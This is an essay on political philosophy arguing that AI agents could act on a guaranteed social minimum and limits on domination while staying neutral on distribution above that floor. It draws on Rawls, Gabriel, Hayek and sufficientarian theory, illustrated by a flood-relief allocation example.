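# Guaranteed Minimums and Limits on Domination as Shared Values for AI Systems

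## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Guaranteed minimums and limits on domination are rules about the worst position a society may leave its members in. A guaranteed minimum, or social minimum, is a level of income, goods or services below which nobody should fall. A limit on domination protects people from anyone who can interfere in their lives without effective checks or accountability. People who want a far more equal society and people who see nothing wrong with large fortunes seem able to accept both rules, often for different reasons. This makes the rules candidates for an AI system's values, since one system has to serve both groups.

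Ordinary requests can raise the problem. Suppose a city has flooded, and the mayor's office asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to divide an emergency fund of 6 million dollars among 2,000 households, without giving it a rule for doing so. Equal shares would be 3,000 dollars a household. Dividing the money in proportion to losses would give most of it to owners of expensive houses, while dividing it in proportion to need would give most of it to tenants who owned little. Each formula expresses a view about justice, and some residents hold each view, so more arithmetic will not settle which one to use.

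Software already influences decisions like this. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Iason Gabriel (2022) noted that algorithmic tools affect who can get welfare support, public housing, loans and insurance.

The proposal for such cases has two parts. First, the agent acts on the values the residents share. It makes sure that every household has shelter, food and medicine, and it refuses any scheme that puts families at the mercy of one person, such as an official who could cut off payments with no appeal. Second, the agent takes no side on anything beyond that. If the minimum costs 2 million dollars, it has no position on the other 4 million, but it can lay out the options, work out what each would do, and ask the city to choose. The minimum and the limit on domination together form a distributive floor, a rule that sets the worst condition anyone may be in and does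 not govern shares above it. Taking no side on those shares is called neutrality above the floor.

Gabriel himself, a research scientist at DeepMind, asks for more than a guaranteed minimum. He applies to AI the difference principle of the American philosopher John Rawls, under which inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. In the flood case, that principle would also require spending the remaining 4 million wherever it most helps the worst-off. Many residents who would feed every flooded family reject that second step, and the guaranteed minimum does not require it.

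Scale is one reason for an AI system to stop there. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, asks the model to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks with so many people that its nudges could have an outsized effect on society. The document also holds uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. An agent that picks a formula for the flood money when nobody named one is acting uninstructed.

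### Agreement and truce

Some political disagreement comes from ignorance or greed, but much of it would remain even if everyone were informed and sincere. Rawls attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the deepest questions of religion and morality are so hard that conscientious people answer them differently, depending on their upbringing, class, occupation and other experience. Reasonable citizens know this, so they will not force their own outlook on others who are also looking for acceptable terms, even when they have the votes.

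In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) considered this diversity permanent in a free society, and thought that only oppressive state power could keep a whole public agreed on one moral or religious doctrine. He therefore looked for a narrower agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for reasons drawn from their own moral or religious outlooks. He compared the shared principles to theorems that follow from different sets of premises. His model case has three parties. The first supports constitutional liberties because its faith teaches toleration, and the second because it holds a liberal philosophy like that of Kant or Mill. The third supports them without relying on a wider doctrine, because it finds that the political values involved normally outweigh whatever opposes them.

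Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, or modus vivendi, which critics might say it amounts to. In a truce, as in a treaty between two hostile states, each side complies only while breaking the agreement would be against its interests, and would abandon it if conditions changed. Rawls's test is whether a party would still support the agreement if it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus it would, because it accepted the principle on moral grounds and those grounds have not changed. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century fails the test. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so toleration would have lasted only until one side was strong enough to do without it.

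The distinction matters in practice for a social minimum. A wealthy voter who supports poor relief because it prevents riots has agreed to a truce, which could end if better policing prevented them instead. Another wealthy voter, who thinks no child should go hungry, would not have that reason to withdraw support. A survey asking whether they favor a minimum would record the same answer from both.

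Rawls may have judged truces too harshly. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, disputes his view that prudence is narrowly self-regarding and so cannot support cooperation or self-restraint. If she is right, a minimum that some people accept out of prudence is more stable than he thought. Rawls also had doubts about consensus. He wrote that it is often impossible until firmly held beliefs change, and he doubted that utilitarians could reliably join one, since restricting some people's liberties might maximize total welfare. He also thought an agreement on principles was worthless unless people agreed on how to judge evidence and apply the principles. In the flooded city, for example, everyone may accept that no household should lack shelter but disagree about whether a relative's sofa counts as shelter.

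### Gabriel's case for principles people can share

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied this line of thought to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel gives two reasons against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI. First, no current theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality, since each either has implications that strike almost everyone as wrong or leaves too much undetermined. Second, even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone to accept it, so a powerful system built on it would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel says this could lead to forms of domination. He concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical" and that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can regard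 as fair.

Gabriel also does not think that a system can avoid the question by learning what people want from their behavior, because people adapt to deprivation. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone who has lived a life of misfortune may be reconciled to having little. An agent that inferred the social minimum from what the poorest flood victims request would probably set it too low. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats human preferences as evidence for alignment but denies that they are its final standard.

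Gabriel then describes three routes to fair principles.

One approach Gabriel considers is overlapping consensus, which he looks for in human rights because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Most people, he suggests, agree that everyone deserves some protection from violence and bodily interference, and the agreement may extend to food, shelter, health care and education. Rights against harm have wide support, but rights to goods and services "command significantly less global support in practice". This is a difficulty for a distributive floor, because its limit on domination is close to the widely supported rights, while its social minimum belongs with the less supported ones. Gabriel judged in 2020 that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. Reviewers who had compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that the same few terms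 recurred, including "justice and fairness", but that there was substantial disagreement about what they required.

Another way to look for shared values is the veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position in society they will hold. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In the strongest version, they would insist that AI work to the greatest benefit of the least well off, which goes well beyond a guaranteed minimum. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people in a similar position would go that far or stop at a minimum.

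The remaining route is social choice, the study of how to combine many individual views into one decision. One mathematical problem is that majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, three equal groups of residents might disagree about the three formulas for the flood money. One group ranks them equal shares, losses, need; another ranks them losses, need, equal shares; and the last ranks them need, equal shares, losses. Two-thirds of the city then prefers equal shares to losses, two-thirds prefers losses to need, and two-thirds prefers need to equal shares. Impossibility theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, show that every method of combining rankings violates some seemingly mild condition. Gabriel has more hope for voting and public discussion, which can give principles legitimacy that a formula cannot. Members of the public helped to write a set of principles for a model in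 2023.

The circle does not undermine a guaranteed minimum if all three groups rank every plan that leaves a family without food below all the others. Any reasonable voting method will then reject those plans, and the groups can go on disagreeing about the rest. This is a good part of the two-part proposal's appeal. But it depends heavily on the groups sharing that ranking, and a strict libertarian who thinks it wrong to tax one person to feed another does not share it.

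Some researchers distrust the search for shared values altogether. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that societies hold together through mechanisms for resolving conflict, without common objectives, and that aiming for alignment may inevitably involve one group imposing its values on others. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine clashes of value should stay visible in deliberation rather than be smoothed over. Neutrality above the floor largely answers both objections, because the agent returns the disputed 4 million to the city as an open question. The first objection still applies at the floor itself, where the agent does act on a value, and anyone who rejects that value will experience it as an imposition.

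### Three kinds of pluralism, and a floor

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model answers a question *x* with the whole window *W*(*x*) of reasonable answers, meaning every answer that has suggestive though inconclusive evidence behind it or that significant parts of the population agree with. If asked about the flood money, it would present all three formulas. A steerably pluralistic model takes a perspective *a* along with the question, and its response *M*(*x*, *a*) should faithfully reflect that perspective, so that it reasons as an egalitarian for one user and as a libertarian for the next. A distributionally pluralistic model matches a chosen population by giving each answer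 as often as that population would.

None of these definitions describes a guaranteed minimum. An Overton-pluralistic reply works in a conversation, but an agent paying out money has to choose one action, and a list of views doesn't determine which. If the agent is steerable, a user could remove the minimum by asking for another perspective, so it would not reliably protect anyone. Matching a population is worse, because if one resident in twenty would cut off families who ignored the evacuation order, a distributionally pluralistic agent would cut them off about one time in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this kind voices harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

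A floor constrains what the model does, whoever is asking. In the same notation, let *F*(*x*) be the set of actions that leave nobody below the minimum or under unchecked power. *M*(*x*, *a*) must then be in *F*(*x*) for every perspective *a*. Within that set, all three kinds of pluralism are useful, and the Overton kind seems well suited to questions about equality above the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues also want models that users can steer "within an acceptable range", though they leave it to others to set the range.

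They count an answer as correct, and not merely reasonable, if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. In these terms, the two-part proposal is the hypothesis that "nobody in the city should go without food" is a correct answer and that every formula for allocating the remaining money is merely a reasonable one. Evidence about what people accept could show either part to be wrong.

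### From written principles to behavior

Developers would give a model the guaranteed minimum as text. A model constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a model's behavior, and Constitutional AI turns those principles into training data. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against the principles and revises it. It also ranks possible answers by how well they fit the principles. Developers use the rankings to train a second model to score answers, then train the first model to favor answers that score well. When Anthropic announced Claude's new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude produces much of this material, including the rankings, and cautioned that a gap remains between the constitution's aims and the models' behavior. Part of that gap comes from how answers are judged. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines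 how much freedom the judge has in deciding which of two answers is better, and argues that current methods allow too much of it with too little scrutiny. If the principle is that nobody should fall below a decent minimum and no text explains "decent", whoever judges the answers decides what the minimum is.

### The order of the work

Researchers therefore have much to do before anyone writes a rule. They first need to decide what counts as agreement, since a bare majority can accept a compromise without agreeing on the values behind it, and people can use the same word while disagreeing about what it means. They then need to define what the minimum contains and which kinds of power amount to domination. After that, they can run experiments to test whether people choose a minimum when they have to pick a rule for sharing money, and survey people across countries to find where they stop agreeing.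 It makes sense to collect principles from the public and draft them into instructions only after these steps, and the instructions should include how to stay neutral on questions above the minimum. The last step is to test a trained model on cases like the flood, with users who strongly want it to take their side.

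## Deciding what counts as agreement

Saying that a society agrees on a guaranteed minimum can mean that most people support the idea, which an opinion poll can measure. It can also mean that people of every outlook, whether Catholic, utilitarian or free-market liberal, have a good reason within that outlook to support it. Rawls's overlapping consensus requires this second kind of agreement.

A policy's popularity may not match the support it has in people's moral outlooks. Suppose that 90 percent of residents in the flooded city want to refuse aid to families who moved there within the past year. Many of those residents belong to churches that teach hospitality to strangers, others believe that aid should depend on need, and the newcomers have no reason to accept the rule. Now suppose that the water has also cut off the county jail, and only 30 percent of residents want to spend emergency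 money on feeding the prisoners. Christian, utilitarian and liberal outlooks all support feeding them. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus counts help given to the hungry and the imprisoned as help given to him. Utilitarians hold that a prisoner's hunger matters as much as anyone else's, and liberals hold that a jail sentence takes away liberty, not food.

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, called a conception of justice "political in the wrong way" if it is tailored to the doctrines that happen to exist in a society. He gave the example of someone who lists the goods a just society should secure by roughly averaging what followers of those doctrines would demand. That average would shift whenever one group grew, so a minimum set this way would be about as fragile as a truce. A developer who trained a model on the average answer to a public survey would be making the same mistake.

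Relying on justification alone is also risky, because a philosopher can then announce a consensus that hardly anyone has joined. Estlund (1996), in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism*, argues that a controversial principle can still belong to an overlapping consensus if reasonable outlooks could accept it, and that people who reject it may be mistaken even if they never see why. On his reading of Rawls, the difference principle meets this test. Yet the political scientist Simone Chambers sees nothing like a consensus on that principle in the United States, and perhaps deep antipathy to it. A company that trained a model on the difference principle would in effect be telling the principle's opponents that they would agree if they reasoned better.

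An AI system that serves millions of people should therefore meet both standards. Gabriel adds that the private goals of a person or company are not enough reason to use AI for public work such as deciding welfare claims. But popularity has to apply to the general rule and not to each person it protects, or a majority could vote to deny prisoners the guaranteed minimum. If nearly everyone accepts that nobody should starve, the agent can rely on that rule to feed people in the jail. Some residents will reply that they were not thinking of prisoners when they accepted the rule, and to that extent the agreement was weaker than it seemed.

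### Where Rawls drew the line

Rawls himself separated a minimum from the further question of equality. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005, first published in 1993) divides the fundamental questions of politics into constitutional essentials, such as the rights and liberties that belong in a written constitution, and matters of basic justice, which include economic and social questions that a constitution does not settle. Rawls counted a social minimum covering basic needs as a constitutional essential, but not the difference principle, although he still thought justice required it. He also allowed that meeting basic needs might come before even the basic liberties, at least so far as people must have those needs met to understand and use their rights.

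Estlund quotes Rawls's four grounds for separating the basic freedoms from principles about economic inequality. The freedoms and the principles do different jobs in a society, and it is more urgent to settle the freedoms. It is also far easier to tell whether a government respects the freedoms, and much easier to agree on what they should be, at least in outline. The social minimum is an awkward case because it distributes goods and yet Rawls groups it with the freedoms.

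A guaranteed minimum does well on urgency. Michelman, in *Antipoverty in Constitutional Law*, argues that a market economy can leave some people unable to support themselves on decent terms, through no fault of their own. Liberals can therefore come to see access to basic necessities as one condition for justifying a state's use of force. The minimum also does fairly well on agreement in outline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* reports a widespread view that a community should try to secure a minimally decent standard of living for its members, though philosophers dispute what the minimum is, what supports it and whether it is justified at all.

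It is hard to tell whether a government has met the guaranteed minimum. A constitution's text shows whether it protects free speech, but not whether people have enough. Michelman (2003), in *The Constitution, Social Rights, and Liberal Political Justification*, sets out a similar objection, that social rights may make a constitution too opaque to do what liberal theories of legitimacy need it to do. South Africa's constitution, for example, gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, but, as Michelman points out, a court cannot promise every applicant a house by tomorrow. The government must instead do its best over time and within its budget, and courts judge whether its policies are reasonable. Almost any policy, from trade to interest rates, could bear on that judgment. If the difference principle is left out of the constitution because it is hard to tell whether a government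 has satisfied it, the same reason seems to count against including the minimum.

One reply is that the classic liberties are vague as well. Michelman notes that competent and sincere courts in different countries reach different answers about hate speech, and that the wording of their constitutions does not explain the differences. He also describes a weaker form of judicial review, in which a court gives its opinion on whether the government has honored a guarantee but does not always have the last word. Another reply is to make the minimum more concrete. An inspector can quickly find out whether a family has drinking water, but experts could argue for years about whether a housing program is reasonable. A concrete minimum avoids the objection but leaves out much of what antipoverty campaigners want it to include.

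The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a different objection to Rawls's position. Rawls asked people behind the veil of ignorance to choose only terms they could live with wherever they ended up, and he called the pressure of living with bad terms the strains of commitment. Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum*, a set of lecture notes, summarizes Waldron's 1986 argument that these strains support a minimum based on need, and that Rawls had not explained why people would need the higher minimum that comes with the difference principle. The two minimums differ most in how they affect the people at the top. Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* points out that a minimum based on need lets the gap between rich and poor keep growing once everyone has enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* uses the term "mixed conceptions" for theories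 that secure the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum without using the difference principle to set that minimum.

Rawls, the best-known defender of the difference principle, conceded part of this and accepted that the minimum had a case of its own. He withdrew his earlier suggestion that people who wanted a minimum might be relying on the difference principle without noticing. But he replied that people can fail to bear the strains of commitment in two ways. They may become resentful and ready for violence, which a minimum covering basic needs would prevent. They may also grow cynical and withdraw from public life because they feel that its principles are not theirs, and such a minimum might not prevent that. He admitted that this argument was less decisive than his case for the basic liberties, and that the difference principle might have little public support. His worry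 about withdrawal still matters for an AI system, because a poor family could fairly resent an agent that presented the minimum as all they were owed as a matter of justice.

Other critics, including the philosophers Bernard Williams, Susan Moller Okin and Brian Barry, read Rawls's later work as a retreat from equality. Okin complained that the priority of liberty had become "a virtual monopoly". Estlund replies that they confused justice with legitimacy, which is roughly whether the state may use its coercive power. A government can be legitimate while following a rival to the difference principle, and Rawls could still say that it falls short of justice. But Estlund describes the constitutional essentials as a list of civil and political liberties and leaves out the social minimum, so his reply defends the difference principle better than it defends the minimum.

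His distinction is still useful for the flood case. An agent can secure only the minimum without believing that justice requires nothing more. Estlund also points to Rawls's rule that a supreme court may not appeal to the difference principle unless the legislature has made it a guideline in a statute. An AI agent could follow the same rule. If the city council votes to spend the remaining 4 million dollars wherever it most helps the worst-off, the agent should do so, but it should not adopt the principle on its own without such a vote.

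### Separate routes to a minimum

Free-market economists' support for a minimum is good evidence that it can be justified across outlooks, since they had little sympathy for redistribution in general. Friedrich Hayek thought that "social justice" was an illusion in a market economy, because nobody decides who gets what. Yet he wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a wealthy society could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy and able to work. He later argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that people in a small community had claims on their neighbors, but these claims weaken in a large market society, so it is legitimate to protect everyone against the risk of being unable to earn a living. He insisted that governments provide the minimum outside the market, without adjusting wages or prices to produce a preferred distribution. He also argued, more prudentially,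 in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that relief protects other people from desperate acts by the needy. This is close to the reasoning of the wealthy voter who fears riots, so the same person can support a minimum both on principle and as a truce.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman observed that poverty distresses people who see it and that they benefit from its relief whoever pays, so each is tempted to leave the giving to others. A thousand comfortable residents might each be willing to give 100 dollars to flood victims if the other 999 did, and still give nothing on their own. Taxing all of them would give each what they wanted. Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose incomes fall below a set line. The weakness of his argument is that it would give the residents no reason to keep paying if the sight of poverty stopped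 distressing them.

Religious traditions make helping the poor a duty, whatever the donor feels. Deuteronomy commands people to open their hands to a poor neighbor and lend enough to meet the need. Muslims who have more than a certain amount of wealth owe zakat, an annual payment that goes mainly to the poor and others in need. Thomas Aquinas held that under natural law people owe the poor whatever they have in superabundance, and that taking another's food in extreme and urgent need is not theft. The Confucian philosopher Mencius thought a ruler should make sure families could feed their parents and children before expecting good conduct from them. These are strong reasons to help the poor, but they do not all support a government program. Some believers hold that the duty falls on individuals and congregations, and that paying a tax cannot fulfill it.

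Utilitarians rely on the fact that money does more good for people who have less of it. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, an extra 1,000 dollars raises the well-being of someone on 5,000 dollars by ln(6,000/5,000), or about 0.18, and that of someone on 100,000 dollars by ln(101,000/100,000), or about 0.01. The poorer person gains roughly 18 times as much. But this reasoning neither guarantees a minimum nor stops at one. It also supports transfers to people who already have enough, and it can justify not helping someone who is very expensive to help. If rescuing one bedridden man costs as much as feeding 40 families, a utilitarian might leave him behind, even though a minimum for everyone would cover him.

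For egalitarians, the minimum is the least that people owe one another. Rawls thought that when some go hungry while others have plenty, we may be troubled by the unmet need rather than the inequality, which is why egalitarians and people who do not mind inequality can both accept a minimum. But their different reasons lead them to somewhat different minimums, sometimes in surprising ways. Rawls opposed public support for people who could work but preferred to surf all day off Malibu, while Friedman, who was far more hostile to the welfare state, designed an income-based payment with no work test.

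### Nozick's dissent

The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected even a guaranteed minimum if the state had to tax people to pay for it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange or gift, and that the state may not take it from them to help others, however poor they are. He compared taxes on earnings to forced labor. Waldron (2011), in *Socioeconomic Rights and Theories of Justice*, uses Nozick as his example of a theorist who seems hostile to socioeconomic rights. Nozick's central objection was that a right to food or housing is a right to things that other people may already own.

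Waldron thinks supporters of a minimum should answer this objection instead of making their opponents sound heartless. He complains that theories of justice often treat such policies as an afterthought, and he counts Rawls's remarks on the social minimum as an example. A right is easy to dismiss as naive if its defenders haven't considered property, desert and other demands on the budget. Waldron would rather defend it within a full theory of justice that also considers those claims.

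Nozick did, however, deny that someone could own the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he liked for a drink, and he allowed that past injustices might be serious enough to justify a more extensive state for a time. He had no objection to voluntary aid, so if private donors gave the flooded city its 6 million dollars to relieve hardship, he could accept an agent that fed every family first. If the money came from taxes, he would object to the taxes no matter who spent the money.

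Excluding Nozick could also preserve a consensus. Rawls requires agreement only among reasonable outlooks, and he does not think an unreasonable outlook must be false. His example in *Justice as Fairness* is the doctrine that there is no salvation outside the church. People may believe it, but using the state's power to impose it on others is unreasonable. By that standard Nozick seems reasonable, since he wants the state to impose less. Rawls nevertheless denied in later work that libertarianism was a form of liberalism, because he thought it lacked reciprocity, the idea that people should offer terms that others could reasonably accept.

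This is partly right, because property rights also depend on force. If police remove a hungry man from a full grain store, he can ask why he should accept the rule they are enforcing, and the owner's fair purchase of the grain may not be an adequate answer. But this is an argument that Nozick is wrong about property, and a developer who used it to call Nozick unreasonable would already have taken a side in that dispute. Worse, if "reasonable" meant accepting a guaranteed minimum, every reasonable person would accept one by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

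Hayek, Aquinas, the utilitarians and the egalitarians all support a guaranteed minimum, and Nozick rejects it on principle. The consensus is still broad enough to justify treating the minimum differently from the difference principle. But an AI system that acts on the minimum should not tell a libertarian user that everyone agrees.

### Article 25 and the covenant

Governments reached broad agreement on a minimum in 1948. On December 10, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Article 25 gives everyone the right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, including food, clothing, housing, medical care and necessary social services. It also gives everyone a right to security in unemployment, sickness, disability, widowhood, old age and other loss of livelihood beyond their control.

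The delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed partly by leaving things out. John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who prepared the first draft, drew on Latin American sources for its social rights, and Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile defended them in the debates. Soviet delegates wanted the text to spell out the duties of the state. The United States accepted the rights but did not accept that they obliged governments to provide the goods directly. Article 25 therefore lists what people should have without saying who must pay for it. The delegates also avoided saying where human dignity comes from. The final text omits both Brazil's proposed statement in Article 1 that human beings are made in the image of God and an earlier draft's claim that nature gave them reason and conscience.

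The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known account of this kind of agreement. He took part in a separate inquiry by UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, into the philosophical basis of human rights. He recalled that someone at one meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought people could agree in practice while keeping their own justifications, which is very close to what Rawls later described. But he also saw that liberals and communists might write the same list and still disagree about which rights should come first when they conflict.

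Because nobody asked delegates why they supported the Declaration, the vote could not show whether they shared its principles or had only accepted a compromise. The vote was also a poor measure of popularity, because most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no delegates, and the delegates who did vote represented governments, some of them unelected.

A binding treaty was a harder test of agreement. The General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1966, and it came into force in 1976. Article 11(1), which Waldron quotes, recognizes a right to an adequate standard of living and to "the continuous improvement of living conditions". Continuous improvement has no stopping point, so the right goes beyond a minimum. The duty that states accepted is weaker than the right, because they must only take steps, to the maximum of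 their available resources, toward realizing the right progressively.

More than 170 states have ratified the covenant, but a count of ratifications can miss support that exists for other reasons and include governments that signed without much intention of complying. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, and Michelman expects no American court to read a claim to state assistance into the national constitution any time soon. Yet the federal government pays for food aid and medical care for poor people. Americans seem to object less to the minimum itself than to making it a right that people can claim from the state. South Africa put social rights in its 1996 constitution but did not ratify the covenant until 2015. Saudi Arabia has not joined, although its government collects zakat.

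The reservations and declarations that states attached to their ratifications show more about where agreement ends. Kuwait declared that its social security provisions apply only to Kuwaitis. France declared that the covenant's articles on work, social security, living standards and education do not override its rules on foreigners' access to jobs or its residence requirements for certain benefits. Both governments disputed who was included in "everyone", not whether people need food and shelter. The flooded city was divided over the same question about its newcomers.

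## Defining the minimum

Article 25 lists food, clothing, housing and medical care but gives no amounts. An agent dividing the flood fund would need those amounts, and would need to know whether they depend on how rich the city is, who qualifies, and whether people can lose their claim by behaving badly. People who agree that nobody should go without can disagree about all of this, so a developer who fills in the details can easily lose some of the agreement that made the minimum attractive. Most of the relevant philosophy falls under sufficientarianism, the family of views that give priority to people who do not have enough.

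### Enough of what, and for whom

Income is the easiest thing to measure, but people need different amounts of it. Someone who spends 400 dollars a month on insulin is worse off than a healthy neighbor with the same income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main alternatives, welfare and capabilities. Welfare means happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Capabilities is Amartya Sen's term for what a person is able to do and be, such as eating properly or taking part in community life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and control over one's environment. Critics object that any such list reflects its writer's idea of a good life.

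In *The Basic Minimum*, Dorsey (2012) argues for a minimum level of welfare. An agent would find this hard to apply because, as Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) point out in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, welfare is private information, whereas outsiders can in principle observe money and capabilities.

Basic needs are a simpler measure. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, describes the guiding idea as first making sure that everybody has enough food, water, shelter and so on. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Social Minimum* summarizes, derive a longer list from two needs, health and autonomy. By autonomy they mean that people know enough to decide for themselves what to do and how. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, objects that needs set the threshold too low. He imagines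 a very wealthy society with a poor group that has everything it needs, and thinks compassion would still favor moving some money to that group. This is a fair criticism of needs as a complete account of justice, but it is closer to a reason for using them to define a shared minimum, because people disagree about whether that transfer should be made.

*Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) defines sufficiency by what people observably consume, without trying to measure their well-being. A short list of such goods, with more for people whose health requires it, is probably the easiest minimum to agree on and check. But a list does not rank its items. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, discusses this problem in Nussbaum's theory, which gives no way to choose between people who lack different capabilities. An agent with one truck may have to choose between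 a family without medicine and a family without shelter. Experiments in which people rank kinds of need may help with such choices.

It is harder to decide how high to set the minimum. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher whose 1987 article started much of the modern debate, wrote that people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. Crisp tentatively suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. Few governments could guarantee either. Even an ordinary good such as health may have no obvious stopping point, since a society could always spend more on it.

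Basili and colleagues describe a possible solution, proposed by Robert Huseby in 2020, that sets two thresholds. People below the lower threshold get priority, and inequality stops mattering only above the higher one. A shared minimum would be the lower threshold. People between the two have more than the minimum but less than many of their neighbors think they should have, and the agent would leave decisions about them to the city.

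Many poverty studies set the line at a fraction of average household income, often half. If the average rises from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars, the line rises from 20,000 to 30,000, and a family on 25,000 becomes poor even though its income hasn't changed. Critics say this confuses poverty with inequality. Sen answers that the same capability costs more in a richer society, where people may need a car or a phone to visit friends and follow what others are talking about. He seems right, but a fraction of the average is a poor way to set a floor that is meant to take no side on inequality, because every gain at the top raises the line. It would be better to fix what people should be able to do and then work out what that costs locally. The Stanford Encyclopedia also defends an absolute global minimum alongside national ones, since in a very poor country even someone on twice the average income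 may be malnourished.

Who the minimum covers can be as controversial as how much it guarantees. The residents of the flooded city already disagree about newcomers, and a minimum defined by welfare may cover more than its supporters expect. Crisp imagines 1,000 people in considerable pain, each at welfare level 6, and a contented dog at level 3. If the minimum is 5, giving the dog better biscuits takes priority over relieving the people's pain, because only the dog is below the minimum. Crisp is willing to take this view seriously, but few residents would. Defining the minimum by a list of human needs avoids the problem but does not settle what people owe to animals.

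Crisp also asks whether to judge a whole life or the present moment. He describes a rich woman whose life has gone very well but who is dying in pain, and thinks compassion favors buying her pain relief over giving a poorer person a small lasting benefit. By the same reasoning, a millionaire stranded on her roof has a claim to rescue despite her wealth.

A definition must also settle whether the minimum depends on a person's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia refers to "reasonable access" to a minimum, which leaves room for conditions. A government can provide access by offering an unemployed person decent work at a wage equal to the minimum, but someone who cannot work must be given the money. There is more disagreement about whether people who are at fault for their own hardship should still be guaranteed the minimum. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, imagines two equally able groups, one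 that works tirelessly in useful jobs and one whose members burn down their own houses. Either the workers get 200 units of advantage and the arsonists 99, or the workers get 100 and the arsonists 200. If the minimum is 100 and takes priority over everything else, the arsonists should get twice as much as the workers, which Knight finds deeply implausible.

His case is effective against strict priority for one last unit, but it does not justify letting arsonists starve. Timmer reports Anders Herlitz's view that policies to secure a social minimum should ignore fault. The agent should also ignore fault in the first days after a flood, if only because it cannot investigate why each family stayed behind before feeding them. Supporters of a minimum, such as Rawls and Friedman, have disagreed about whether people who can work should later have to, so the city should decide whether to require it.

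### Three households and one delivery

An agent with a defined minimum still needs a rule for when it cannot bring everyone up to that minimum. Suppose 10 days of food is enough, three households have 2, 9 and 20 days' worth, and the agent can make only one delivery before dark. Road conditions limit how much it can deliver to each house.

| Delivery | Days of food afterward | Households with enough | Total shortfall | Total food |
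|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day's food to the household with 9 | 2, 10, 20 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 days' food to the household with 2 | 7, 9, 20 | 1 | 4 | 36 |
| 12 days' food to the household with 20 | 2, 9, 32 | 1 | 9 | 43 |

Let *x*ᵢ be the days of food that household *i* has, and *t* the line. The simplest rule, counting heads, maximizes *N*, the number of households with *x*ᵢ ≥ *t*, so it sends one day's food to the household with 9 days' worth. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, treat this as the core sufficientarian criterion, and Frankfurt recommended it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) instead requires people to be above the line, not merely on it. By that standard, no delivery gives another household enough, so counting heads ranks all the deliveries equally.

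A different rule minimizes the total shortfall, *S* = Σ max(0, *t* − *x*ᵢ), where anyone at or above the line adds zero. The households start with a shortfall of 8 + 1 = 9. Sending 5 days' food to the household with 2 cuts this to 4, and neither of the other deliveries gets it below 8. Someone who ignored the line and maximized total food, Σ *x*ᵢ, would send 12 days' food to the household that already had 20. Council members who all accept a 10-day minimum could still disagree about whether the truck should go to the hungriest household or to the one nearest the line. A member who thinks the minimum can be overridden when meeting it sacrifices too much total food could even argue for the household with 20.

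Minimizing total shortfall treats every missing day alike. Suppose one household has 2 days' food and another has 6, and the agent can send either 2 days' food to the first or 3 to the second. Minimizing the total means making the larger delivery, although many people would rather help the poorer household. Basili and colleagues analyze a rule that would do this, because it makes the largest individual shortfall as small as possible and uses the next largest to break ties.

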